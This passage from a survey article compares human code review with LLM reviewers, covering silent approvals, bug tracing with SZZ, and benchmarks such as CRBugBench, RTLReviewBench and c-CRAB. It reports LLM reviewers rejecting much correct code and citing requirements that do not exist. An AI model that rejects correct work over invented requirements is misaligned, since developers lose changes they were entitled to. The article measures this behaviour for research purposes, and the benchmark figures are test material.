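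Gön and colleagues also inspected some reviews by hand and found that those without comments were superficial 3.5 times as often as those with comments. The ratio alone doesn't show whether most reviews without comments were superficial. That share would be 14% if 4% of commented reviews were superficial, and 70% if 20% were. If the raters could see which reviews had comments, the lack of comments may also have influenced their judgement.

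In *The Merge Is the Signature*, a blog essay that brought the 64.7% figure to a wider audience, Voss argues that an approval looks the same in a project's history whether a reviewer understood the change, a reviewer only glanced at it, or a rule merged it automatically without a reviewer. Voss accepts that automatic merging is sensible for small routine updates that pass their tests, and that a team cannot work if it distrusts every line. But Voss objects that people who later investigate a failure will read all of these approvals as considered judgements.

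Reviewers have little to say about some changes. In an analysis of 973 ConQAT tasks, Beller and colleagues found that bug fixes led to fewer edits during review than other work, and that edits increased with the number of files and lines changed. Silent approvals are less worrying if they are mostly of one-line fixes than if they are of 400-line changes.

Another possible reason is trust in the author, or long experience of working together. ConQAT's developers attributed the small number of edits in recent tasks to a practised pair who had done much of the work. Beller and colleagues found no significant difference between ConQAT's reviewers in how many edits their reviews produced, and the developers thought that years of collaboration had given them common standards. An author who knows those standards can meet them before submitting, so a reviewer who requests no changes may be right.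 The reviewer may also have stopped checking a colleague's work. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to show reviewers the same code under different authors' names, a comparison that project records do not provide.

People may also have discussed the change elsewhere. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said they talk to the author in person for 20 to 40% of reviews. Sony Mobile held regular review meetings, which a count of comments would have missed. ConQAT, by contrast, required people to write down any suggestion they had made aloud. A lack of written comments is therefore stronger evidence in some projects than in others that the reviewer made no suggestions, and researchers have to ask the developers which rules apply.

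The timing of an approval is the best evidence that a reviewer did not read the change. If someone approves 1,000 lines two minutes after the author uploads them, they cannot have studied every line. McIntosh and colleagues apply this principle with a threshold of 200 lines an hour, but note that it misses reviewers who leave a change untouched for days and then rush. A log of which files the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be more informative, though it could not prove that they understood the code.

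Gön and colleagues also found that pull requests without comments had more late commits, which are edits the author adds after the reviewer has approved. Unless someone checks these edits, the merged code includes unreviewed changes, however carefully the reviewer read the earlier version.

Evidence is mixed on whether silent approvals let through more bugs. McIntosh and colleagues linked undiscussed changes to later defects in all three releases they could test. Gön and colleagues found no significant difference between commented and uncommented pull requests in how often developers reopened the associated issues, the bug reports or requests that the change was supposed to resolve. But the two studies measured different things. A reopened issue usually means that the change did not do its job, and a change can resolve its own issue while breaking something else, as the online shop's discount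 change did. If reviewers tend to stay silent on easy changes, those changes should also fail less often, so equal failure rates could even mean that reviewers checked them less carefully.

### Reasons to review besides finding bugs

Many developers value code review for more than the bugs it catches. Of the programmers at Microsoft, 44% gave finding defects as their top motivation and 39% gave code improvement. All but one of the interviewees also mentioned learning. Reviewers learn how unfamiliar parts of the product work, and authors learn about conventions or existing code they could have used. Some managers valued review because it prepares a second person to take over when the expert on a component is away.

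Review also makes changes visible to the team. One developer whom Bacchelli and Bird observed added a mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would know about the change before it went in. Managers wanted to ensure that nobody could alter the product in secret. Reviewers sometimes propose a better design, too. Finding a better design was the top motivation for review among 17% of programmers, but only 4 of the 165 managers mentioned it.

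The maintainability comments in these records can have economic value. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues in which two systems did the same things but one had worse-organised code. Developers took 28% longer to add features to the worse system and 36% longer to fix its errors. Testing cannot detect disorganised code that works correctly, so comparing testing and review only by the bugs they find leaves out most of what reviewers report. Fixing such code helps most when a team will keep modifying the software for years, and has almost no benefit if nobody will change it again.

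Review also takes considerable time. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing others' changes, and that the median wait for all the necessary approvals is about 24 hours. Review also may not deliver the benefits developers expect. *Do code reviews lead to fewer code smells?* (2024) examined whether poor review practices go with more "code smells", signs of bad structure such as very long methods or duplicated code. It found little or no correlation, although the practitioners consulted still believed that review helps keep code maintainable. Review comments also provide little evidence that developers share knowledge this way. Bacchelli and Bird found that only 12 of 570 comments pointed the code's author to something to learn from, though they had expected few because people can learn from a review without writing anything about it.

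The other purposes of review can justify keeping it in a project where it catches few bugs, but they do not make an approval better evidence that the code works. Bacchelli and Bird warned that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught". Several of the benefits also require a human reviewer. A team that uses software to review its code may still get comments about bugs and readability, but no second developer becomes familiar with the code.

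### Unknown causes and undiscovered bugs

None of the studies of later defects assigned changes at random to careful or careless review, so other differences between the components could explain their results. For example, the nine components of Qt's serial port code were among those with the most later defects, and no more than 10% of the changes to any of them were reviewed. McIntosh and colleagues explain that much of this code began in an incubation area with lax review rules. The missing reviews may have let bugs through, but code from an incubation area is also new and experimental, and might have had more bugs whatever the review rules.

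Reviewers also choose where to put their effort. Thongtanunam (2017) found that modules with past defects, and modules that later proved defective, tended to get less reviewer attention than clean modules. Neglect may have caused the defects. Alternatively, reviewers may avoid old, tangled code because it is hard to understand, and that complexity may cause the defects. Regression can adjust for measured differences, such as size and past defects, but nobody has a good measure of how difficult a change is to get right.

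A team could find out whether review reduces defects by randomly assigning some of its changes to a second, independent review and comparing the repairs each group needed later. But it would still count only the bugs that somebody found. McIntosh and colleagues identified defects from repairs in the six months after release, so bugs found later, or never found, did not count. A component can have few reported bugs because few people use it. Heavily used code may get more reviews and also more bug reports, which would make review look less effective than it is.

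Records can therefore set an upper limit on recall but not a lower limit. If reviewers catch 60 bugs and users later report another 20, recall was at most 75%. If 40 more remain undiscovered, recall was only 50%.

False rejections are even harder to count, because a sound change that a reviewer rejects never runs, so nobody learns that it would have worked. The closest substitute is the share of objections that people later withdrew or overruled. Authors and reviewers agreed to drop 7 to 9% of review suggestions in the two ConQAT samples and 35% in GROMACS. Mäntylä and Lassenius report that 22% of the findings were false alarms in 130 inspection sessions that Siy and Votta studied. Human reviewers do raise mistaken objections in everyday work, but these figures describe individual comments, not the share of sound changes that drew an objection.

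## LLM verdicts on small programs known to be correct or faulty

Tests of LLMs on short programs usually include correct programs as well as faulty ones, unlike the experiments on human reviewers. Current LLMs rarely accept a planted fault in these tests. The dispute has been about how much correct code they reject, and much of it concerned whether the programs labeled correct really were.

### One requirement, two programs

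In a paired design, each task has a written requirement, a program that meets it, and a faulty version of that program. The model is given the requirement and only one of the two programs, and answers yes or no on whether the program meets the requirement. Both programs come from the same task, so a gap between the false rejection and false acceptance rates cannot be due to one set of tasks being harder to understand.

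QuixBugs, a collection of 40 small programs with known bugs, includes this function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(b, a % b)
```

The faulty version ends with `return gcd(a % b, b)` instead. Given 35 and 21, it calls itself with 14 and 21 repeatedly and never finishes. In one of the studies below, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected this version, traced these calls and proposed a correct last line.

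Most of the other tasks come from two larger collections. HumanEval has 164 Python problems like those companies set in job interviews, and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has simpler ones.

### Early reports that LLMs reject correct code

Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, asked two models to classify 492 solutions that older AI tools had written for HumanEval as correct or faulty. GPT-4o classified 68.5% correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. GPT-4o accepted only 42% of HumanEval's own reference solutions. Gemini accepted 67%, but it also passed more of the faulty code. Both models are now well out of date, so these figures are of historical interest only.

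Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested five models, including the same two, on more than 700 pairs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. It compared three prompts. The first asked for only a verdict, and the second asked for a verdict with an explanation. The third, the "full" prompt, asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

When the prompt asked models for an explanation and a repair as well as a verdict, average false rejection rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. GPT-4o changed the most, rejecting 26% of the correct HumanEval programs with the verdict-only prompt and 73% with the full one. Mistral Small, by contrast, rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs when it had to explain its verdict, and accepted more faulty ones.

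Jin and Chen also sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 of these rejections. Nearly half claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that did not exist, 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that the explanation described as satisfactory.

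The researchers noted that their error rates depended on an assumption, namely that the reference programs and their tests captured what each requirement meant.

### "Correct" programs that were wrong

Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* checked that assumption in November 2026. Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six current models, each from a different company and most of them smaller, cheaper versions. With the original labels and scoring, these models rejected 14.9% of the correct programs under the bare prompt and 20.3% under the full one, about a third of the original rates. Newer models probably account for much of the difference, but the sampling settings and the method of accessing the models had also changed.

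Farrag then audited the labels. The test for each MBPP program defined a function containing three assertions, statements that stop the program if a result is wrong. Nothing called that function, so any program that loaded passed the test. All 533 "correct" MBPP entries had passed, and so had 252 of the faulty ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 26 of the "correct" entries failed and none of the faulty ones passed.

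The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different requirements, and the same correct program appeared in about six pairs on average. Eight reference programs that failed stronger tests appeared 46 times in total, so a model that rightly rejected one of them could be penalized for it repeatedly.

Some of the faulty labels were also mistaken. More than half of the distinct MBPP programs labeled faulty (277 of 528) did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore. In 28 cases, indentation was the only difference from a reference program with no known defect. A model that followed its instructions and accepted one of these 28 programs was counted as making a false acceptance.

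After the audit and the addition of Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, the set held 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled faulty. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the programs labeled correct, concentrating on the 135 that at least one model had rejected under the full prompt, and eventually found defects in 79 of the 424. One MBPP task, for example, asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Its reference program returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many Java translations failed when a number grew too large for its type. The models had often rejected programs for the right reason. The check of rejected programs newly confirmed 39 defects, and a model had already named 29 of them.

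| Models and labels | False rejection, bare prompt | False rejection, full prompt | False acceptance, bare prompt | False acceptance, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

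The last row probably understates false rejection. Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, so some defective programs that every model accepted must still be counted as correct, which lowers the rate. The figures also depend on how strictly one reads a requirement. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit count as correct, false rejection is 5.0% with the bare prompt and 8.7% with the full prompt.

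Jin and Chen's central finding held, though the effect was smaller. All six models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and repair, but with the corrected labels the rise was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 18.8 in the original study.

### Sensitivity and criterion in the replication

With both error rates available, the two signal detection measures can be calculated. H is one minus false acceptance, and F is false rejection. For the bare prompt in the last row of the table, H is 0.990 and F is 0.037:

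d′ = 2.33 − (−1.79) = 4.11

c = −(2.33 − 1.79) / 2 = −0.27

For the full prompt, H is 0.992 and F is 0.059, which gives d′ = 3.97 and c = −0.42. The criterion is negative for both prompts, which indicates a bias toward rejection, and the full prompt increases that bias without improving sensitivity. These values pool six quite different models. On the audited labels, with the bare prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%.

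A low rate of false rejection can still produce many false alarms if most code is correct. Farrag calculated the results for 100 programs, 10 of them faulty. The bare prompt would catch 9.9 of the faulty programs and reject 3.3 correct ones, so a quarter of its rejections would be mistaken. The full prompt would catch the same number but reject 5.3 correct programs, so about a third of its rejections would be mistaken.

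Along with the extra false alarms, developers get useful explanations and repairs. For faulty programs rightly rejected under the full prompt, other LLMs judged that the models' explanations identified the planted fault 99.5% of the time, and 93.1% of the models' repairs passed the tests. But of the 121 repairs the models proposed for programs with no known defect, 29% failed the tests or did not run.

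Jin and Chen had suggested using these repairs to catch mistaken rejections. Their filter runs the original program and the model's repair on the same inputs, and overturns the rejection if the two behave identically or if only the repair fails. It cut false rejection by more than half in their study, and in the replication it overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. Many of the other rejections were justified. In 64 cases the program and the repair gave different answers to an input that the requirement allowed, and in 57 of them the requirement supported the repair.

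The ability to run code did not prevent false rejections either. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and had permission to execute Python. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 that had passed the audit (18%), though some of those may have had real defects. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program, which could not show that the submitted version fails.

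### Defects that nobody planted

The false-acceptance rates of about 1% apply to faults that researchers planted or that were obvious enough for a test suite to catch. The 79 defective reference programs are a harder test, because the people who wrote them believed they were correct.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of how often the models accepted the 79 defective programs that had been labelled correct. Six models gave about 474 verdicts on these programs with each prompt. With the bare prompt, the models rejected programs labelled correct about 270 times before Farrag removed the 79, and about 77 times afterwards. The difference of about 193 rejections is about 41% of the 474 verdicts, so the models accepted the defective programs roughly 59% of the time. The same calculation for the full prompt gives an acceptance rate of about 40%.

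Some of those acceptances are forgivable, because 29 of the 79 programs fail only at a numeric limit. With those 29 excluded, the models still accepted nearly half of the defective programs under the bare prompt and about 30% under the full prompt. The true rates may well be higher, since defects that every model overlooked were the least likely to be found.

If H is 0.41 and F is still 0.037, d′ falls to about 1.6 and c rises to about +1.0, a clear lean toward approval. The models' threshold for objecting is the same in both calculations, but subtle defects produce weaker evidence of a fault than planted ones, so more of them stay below it. The same reviewer can therefore look too strict in a test with obvious faults and too permissive in one with subtle faults.

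The full prompt barely improved detection of planted faults, but it raised the rejection rate for unplanted defects from about 41% to about 60%. A team that worries about subtle errors might accept the extra false alarms in return.

### The same asymmetry in hardware code

Engineers describe a chip's circuits at the register-transfer level (RTL) in specialised languages such as Verilog. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of correct and faulty Verilog modules. Most of the faulty modules were failed attempts by LLMs, and engineers inserted the faults in the other 17. A simulator confirmed every label. Twelve models judged one module at a time against its specification, without tools.

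| Model | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all except Llama accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Ten of the twelve rejected correct modules more often than they accepted faulty ones, so they leaned toward objecting. The other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended reasoning, each made so few errors (three or four false acceptances and two false rejections) that it is uncertain which way they lean.

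The mistaken objections resembled those Jin and Chen found. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, demanded a reset or timing style that the specification did not mention, or rejected legal constructs from a newer version of the language. Repeating the question helped little. When Mahmud had each of three models judge every module five times, 93 to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts, so a majority vote mostly repeated the same mistakes.

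A high catch rate can also overstate the ability of a model that rejects almost everything. Llama flagged 74% of the faulty modules but identified the defect in only 41%. This gap was small for the stronger models, and across all twelve models, 94% of the correct objections cited the real fault.

Uncorrected label errors in this benchmark would have made the models look considerably more lenient than they were, the opposite of the effect in MBPP. Six of the original 120 "faulty" modules had no logic fault and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs produced half of the apparent false acceptances (59 of 118) before Mahmud removed them.

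Mahmud also found that artificial bugs, made by altering a single operator or value, were easier to catch than real LLM bugs. On 42 designs that had both kinds, the models missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. A single wrong symbol may stand out more than a mistake in plausible LLM-written code.

Much of the over-rejection by weaker models came from the standard prompt, which asked for a verdict before a reason. In 15 responses a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and arrived at the opposite conclusion. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 59% to 19%, and those of the open model Gemma 4 from 39% to 16%. Gemma missed no more faults than before, so it had become better at telling correct modules from faulty ones. GPT-4.1's false acceptances rose from 2% to 9%, so its drop in false rejections came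 partly from greater leniency. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict brought no overall improvement. That may help explain Jin and Chen's result, because their prompts also placed the explanation after the verdict, where it could only justify the answer.

### From short programs to real changes

On short programs with written requirements, current LLMs do not generally lean toward approval, and several reject much of the correct code. The human experiments do not provide a comparable rate of false rejection.

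The tests may encourage objections. Mahmud's prompt, for example, included a warning not to assume that valid syntax meant working code. The programs are also tiny. Half of the Verilog modules had 22 lines or fewer, and the prompt contained everything needed to judge them. Some of the reference solutions may have appeared in the models' training data.

Real changes often depend on requirements that nobody wrote down. Nobody documented that the online shop's `discount_for` must return a number, but the billing code relies on it. A model that objected to `None` there would prevent the crash at the checkout, but on a paired test it would be inventing a requirement. Imagining unstated requirements is therefore an error in these tests but sometimes useful in a project, provided that the reviewer can find out which requirements are real.

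Missing code is also hard to catch, because a diff does not show what the author forgot. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to resolve issues in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' tests, 76 of them because something was missing. One issue concerned a database filter that should accept only `True` or `False`. The agent added a check for those two values, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepted 1.

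GPT-4.1, which rejected most of the correct Verilog modules, behaved very differently on these changes. In a small preliminary set where it saw only the issue and the patch, it caught 27% of the faulty attempts and rejected almost none of the good ones. On 122 further attempts, Guo and colleagues gave it organised but unverified notes about possible omissions, and it rejected 69% of the faulty attempts and 62% of the good ones. When given the official test results, it judged all 122 correctly. A real reviewer would not have those tests, but the comparison shows that one model's tendency to approve or reject can depend strongly on the evidence in its prompt.

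A larger study, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), found that newer models leaned toward approval. Li asked three of them whether patches from 35 coding agents resolved 250 real issues. Each model received the issue and the patch but not the rest of the repository.

| Reviewing model | Failed patches accepted (median across agents) | Successful patches rejected (median across agents) |
|---|---|---|
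| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

All three models wrongly accept faulty code more often than they wrongly reject correct code, the reverse of the usual pattern on short programs. The studies used different models, prompts and kinds of fault, so comparing them cannot show what caused the reversal. But the agents were trying to resolve each issue, so their failures were probably more like the subtle defects in Farrag's reference programs than like planted bugs.

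Label errors explain only a little of this lean. The official tests sometimes require behaviour that the issue never mentions, so a patch can fail them and still be a reasonable solution. Li had another LLM, GPT-5.5, compare a sample of patches with the maintainers' fix. GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23% of the failing patches that most of the reviewing models had accepted, and for 49% of the passing patches that most had rejected. The second figure suggests that some of those rejections were justified. Adjusting for these disputes lowered average false acceptance by only two to four percentage points, to between 34% and 57% depending on the model.

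## How many historical bugs LLM reviewers find in real projects

Researchers can test LLM reviewers on bugs that a project has already confirmed and fixed. When they can identify the change that introduced a bug, they give that change to the reviewer and check whether its findings include the bug. The pull requests and mistakes are real, and the reviewer can explore the whole repository. In the largest test of this kind, the best agent reported about 72% of the known bugs. Comparisons with people are much less certain, because how well people appear to do depends largely on how researchers collect the bugs.

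### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Researchers usually trace bugs with SZZ, a method named after the initials of the three people who published it in 2005. SZZ finds the lines that a bug's fix deleted or altered. It then uses Git, the software that stores most repositories' history, to look up the commit (a saved set of edits) that last changed each of those lines before the fix. These commits are suspected of introducing the bug.

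If the online shop's developers repair the checkout by changing `return None` back to `return 0`, SZZ looks up the deleted line and correctly identifies the discount change. If they instead edit the subtraction in the billing file so that it treats `None` as zero, SZZ identifies the last change to that line, perhaps made years earlier. If they only insert a new check above the subtraction, the repair deletes nothing, and SZZ has no line to look up.

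Both failures are well known. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, notes that SZZ fails when the fix and the faulty commit have no file in common. For *SZZBench* (2026), Higo, Kondo and colleagues built 279 small artificial histories with known answers and ran SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. In 14 of the histories the fix only added code, and no tool identified a suspect commit for any of these. Artificial histories cannot show how often this happens in real projects, but benchmarks built with SZZ probably contain too few bugs caused by something the author forgot. Reviewers also find such bugs hard to catch.

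Yang and colleagues collected two kinds of bug for their benchmark, CRBugBench. The first kind is bugs that a human reviewer reported and the author fixed before the merge. These don't have to be traced back to the faulty change, because the reviewer's comment is attached to it. The researchers sampled threads for each project from 1.4 million discussion threads and used an LLM to remove comments on style, naming and similar matters, which left 865 bugs.

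The second kind is escaped bugs. The researchers sampled up to 200 merged bug fixes per project, each linked to a detailed bug report. They traced each fix with SZZ and paired it with the pull request that accounted for most of the suspect lines. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked 1,168 of these pairings and rejected 432, so SZZ alone would have left many wrong pairings in the data. Further screening left 689. The final open-source set has 500 tasks of each kind, from 98 projects in five programming languages.

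The researchers inspected 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real and detectable with the available context. The LLM check may have made the benchmark slightly easier for LLMs, because it could have removed bugs that a model fails to recognise even when shown the repair. Outsiders can also misidentify the commit that caused a bug. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, avoided that problem by collecting repairs in which the developers had named the faulty commit.

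### What the agents found

The researchers deleted all later history from the repository and restricted internet access so that agents could not look up the fix. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether each finding matched the description of the known bug. On 40 reviews, the judges agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' labels. The main score is the share of tasks in which one of the agent's five most serious findings identified the bug.

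| Model | Bugs caught before merge | Escaped bugs | Average findings per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

All ten models in the study did worse on escaped bugs than on bugs people had reported during review, which is unsurprising because a person had already noticed every bug in the second group. Averaged over both groups, recall rose from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5, over about five months of model development. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

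The researchers built another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Four of the strongest models reviewed these changes and performed up to 25.5% worse than on the open-source tasks. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% of the open-source ones, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have lacked knowledge of the company's products. The open-source scores could be too high, because the public projects, including the later fixes, may have been in the models' training data, while the private code cannot have been.

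### Which changes and bugs are harder

Yang and colleagues took their hypotheses from research on human review and tested them with a regression, which estimates how one trait relates to detection when the others stay the same. The results are odds ratios. If an agent detects 72% of bugs, its odds of detecting a bug are 72 to 28, or 2.57. An odds ratio of 0.59 lowers those odds to 1.52, a detection rate of 60%.

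| Trait of the change or bug | Odds ratio for detection |
|---|---|
| More changed lines (one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 |
| A mixture of code, tests, configuration and so on | 0.80 |
| The change fixes a bug (compared with adding a feature) | 0.52 |
| The bug affects usability (compared with basic function) | 0.45 |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 |
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 |

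Like people, agents therefore have trouble with large changes and with defects that depend on code elsewhere. Neither the programming language nor the size of the repository had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that agents overlook new bugs in a bug fix because they concentrate on whether the fix works. Severe bugs may be easier to find partly because the standard prompt told agents to report only important problems.

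These are associations, and some of the traits are uncertain. For example, an LLM labeled which bugs were visible in the diff, and its labels matched human labels less closely than the judges' verdicts did.

### Much reading and little testing

Across all ten models, the agents ran code in only 8% of their turns, but this sometimes revealed a bug that other models had missed. While reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on some of them, and reported that the code found a video's identifier on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. In another task, Opus 5 installed a development kit and built a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

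In most misses, the agent had opened the file containing the bug. The six strongest models opened that file in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. In more than half of the misses, then, the agent reported a different problem in that file.

Agents sometimes accepted the author's account of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description explained what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. Both cases come from 20 tasks that the researchers selected because the agents had disagreed or performed differently, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. The models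 might also have missed the Selenium bug without the description.

### Did people catch only half of the bugs?

Yang and colleagues write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, the best agent catches 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. Only the agent's score was measured. The human score is 50% because the researchers selected 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that they had missed. The combined score assumes that people would again catch all of the first group and none of the second, so it is the average of 100% and the agent's 64.2% on the second group.

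With a different mix of the same two kinds of bug, the comparison changes:

| Share of bugs caught before merge | People | Opus 5 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| 50% (as in CRBugBench) | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% |

The mix of caught and missed bugs that researchers choose determines the human score but barely changes the agent's. In a benchmark where human reviewers had caught 80% of the bugs, people would appear to beat the agent.

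In a footnote, the researchers report that their data collection produced almost equal numbers of the two kinds, 49.7% and 50.3%, and that other projects may differ. But they collected the two kinds differently. They sampled up to 90 discussion threads and up to 200 bug fixes per project, then kept only the 12 best-traced fixes. Different limits could have produced a different balance, even if the reviewers had performed the same.

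The data also omit bugs that nobody has found, and counting them would lower any estimate of human recall. Adding the missing bugs whose fixes only added code would change the estimate too. None of the filters for escaped bugs required that anyone had reviewed the faulty change, so we can't assume that a person looked for each bug and failed to find it. Some of the changes may have been merged after a quick approval or without one.

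The same selection problem affects the comparison by bug type and severity. In the regression, people appeared much better than agents at catching maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.70), but worse at catching severe bugs (0.45) and bugs that made software unreliable (0.59). Escaped bugs entered the benchmark only if someone reported faulty behaviour and someone else fixed it. Code that is hard to maintain seldom prompts such a report, so the benchmark would include few of the maintainability problems that people missed. Severe failures are more likely to be reported than trivial ones, which would make people look worse on severe bugs. People and agents may really have these different strengths, and the comments described below also suggest that people are better on maintainability, but CRBugBench alone cannot establish this.

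The agent still identified 64.2% of the bugs that had got past these projects' usual checks and later needed repair. To find out whether it does better than a person, researchers would have to give the same changes to people who had not seen them before.

### Why another benchmark reports one third

A month after CRBugBench, another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), gave a far less favourable result. The best systems detected about 33% of known bugs, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, detected 8.1%.

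Their main test has 174 escaped bugs from 11 Python projects, more than a third of them from the web framework Django. The bugs come from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software issues widely used to test coding agents. The researchers traced each bug with Git's blame command and kept only those they could link to a single pull request. The test includes no bugs that reviewers caught before the merge, so the CRBugBench result to fairly compare it with is Opus 5's 64.2%, not its overall 71.9%.

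The models were also older or smaller. Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two open models. Of the reviewers, only Gemini Code Assist could search the repository or run code. In the simpler set-up, the model received the title, description and diff in a single request. The other, called Reflexion, had the model reread the diff and improve its own review. This raised the detection rate from 23.4% to 33.7% for GPT-5 mini and from 28.9% to 33.0% for GPT-5.2.

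GPT-5 mini was tested on both benchmarks. On CRBugBench, where it could explore the repository, it found 33.8% of the escaped bugs within its top ten findings, almost exactly its Reflexion score on CR-Bench-v2. The match may be partly luck, since the bugs and set-ups differ, but it suggests that the two studies' results are much closer than their headline figures imply. Much of the difference between 33% and 64% probably comes from the newer model.

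Gemini Code Assist's low score is harder to explain because Google does not disclose which model it uses or how it works. The judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs. A team that measured only whether developers liked its comments would not discover those misses.

### Human comments as the answer key

Many benchmarks check whether an LLM raises the same points that people raised in their comments on a pull request, instead of tracing bugs. This covers design and maintainability problems, which rarely lead to a bug report, but an LLM gets no credit for a correct finding that the human reviewers did not mention.

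Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tried to make the comparison more objective with their benchmark, c-CRAB. An LLM turned each suitable human comment into an automated test that failed on the submitted code and passed on the corrected version. A tool then reviewed the original change, a separate coding agent revised the code according to that review, and the researchers ran the test on the revised code. The final set has 234 comments from 184 pull requests.

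Claude Code led to a passing test for 32.1% of the comments, Devin for 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent for 23.1%, and Codex for 20.1%. At least one of the four succeeded on 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100%, but this too is a result of the benchmark's design, because the researchers kept only comments that the coding agent could use to pass the test.

Only 42 of the tests run the code and check its behaviour. The other 192 inspect the program's text, which can penalise a reviewer who finds the right problem but suggests a different fix. In one change, a developer had limited the names of some data columns to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code warned that 200 characters might be too few and suggested 400, or documenting the limit. It had noticed the problem, though its fix was weaker, but it failed because the test checked for the human reviewer's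 field type. On the tests that ran the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% useful. The tools commented more often than people on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less often on documentation, design and maintainability. A tool can therefore match few human comments because it comments on different kinds of problems.

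An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, matched people even less often. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) examined 739 human comments on 240 pull requests and found 447 that recommended an improvement. They gave the affected files to ChatGPT and compared its comments with the human ones by hand. ChatGPT made the same recommendation in 10% of cases, or 23% if we include cases where it raised a related issue vaguely or with a different solution.

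The researchers then checked a sample of ChatGPT's other comments. Of those they could assess, 43% were meaningful, 25% were wrong or irrelevant, and the rest were too general to act on. One of the meaningful comments reported a bug that the human review had missed, so a scoring method based on matching human comments would give ChatGPT no credit for it. The new code was supposed to shorten two lists of web domains, but it stored the shortened second list under the first list's name.

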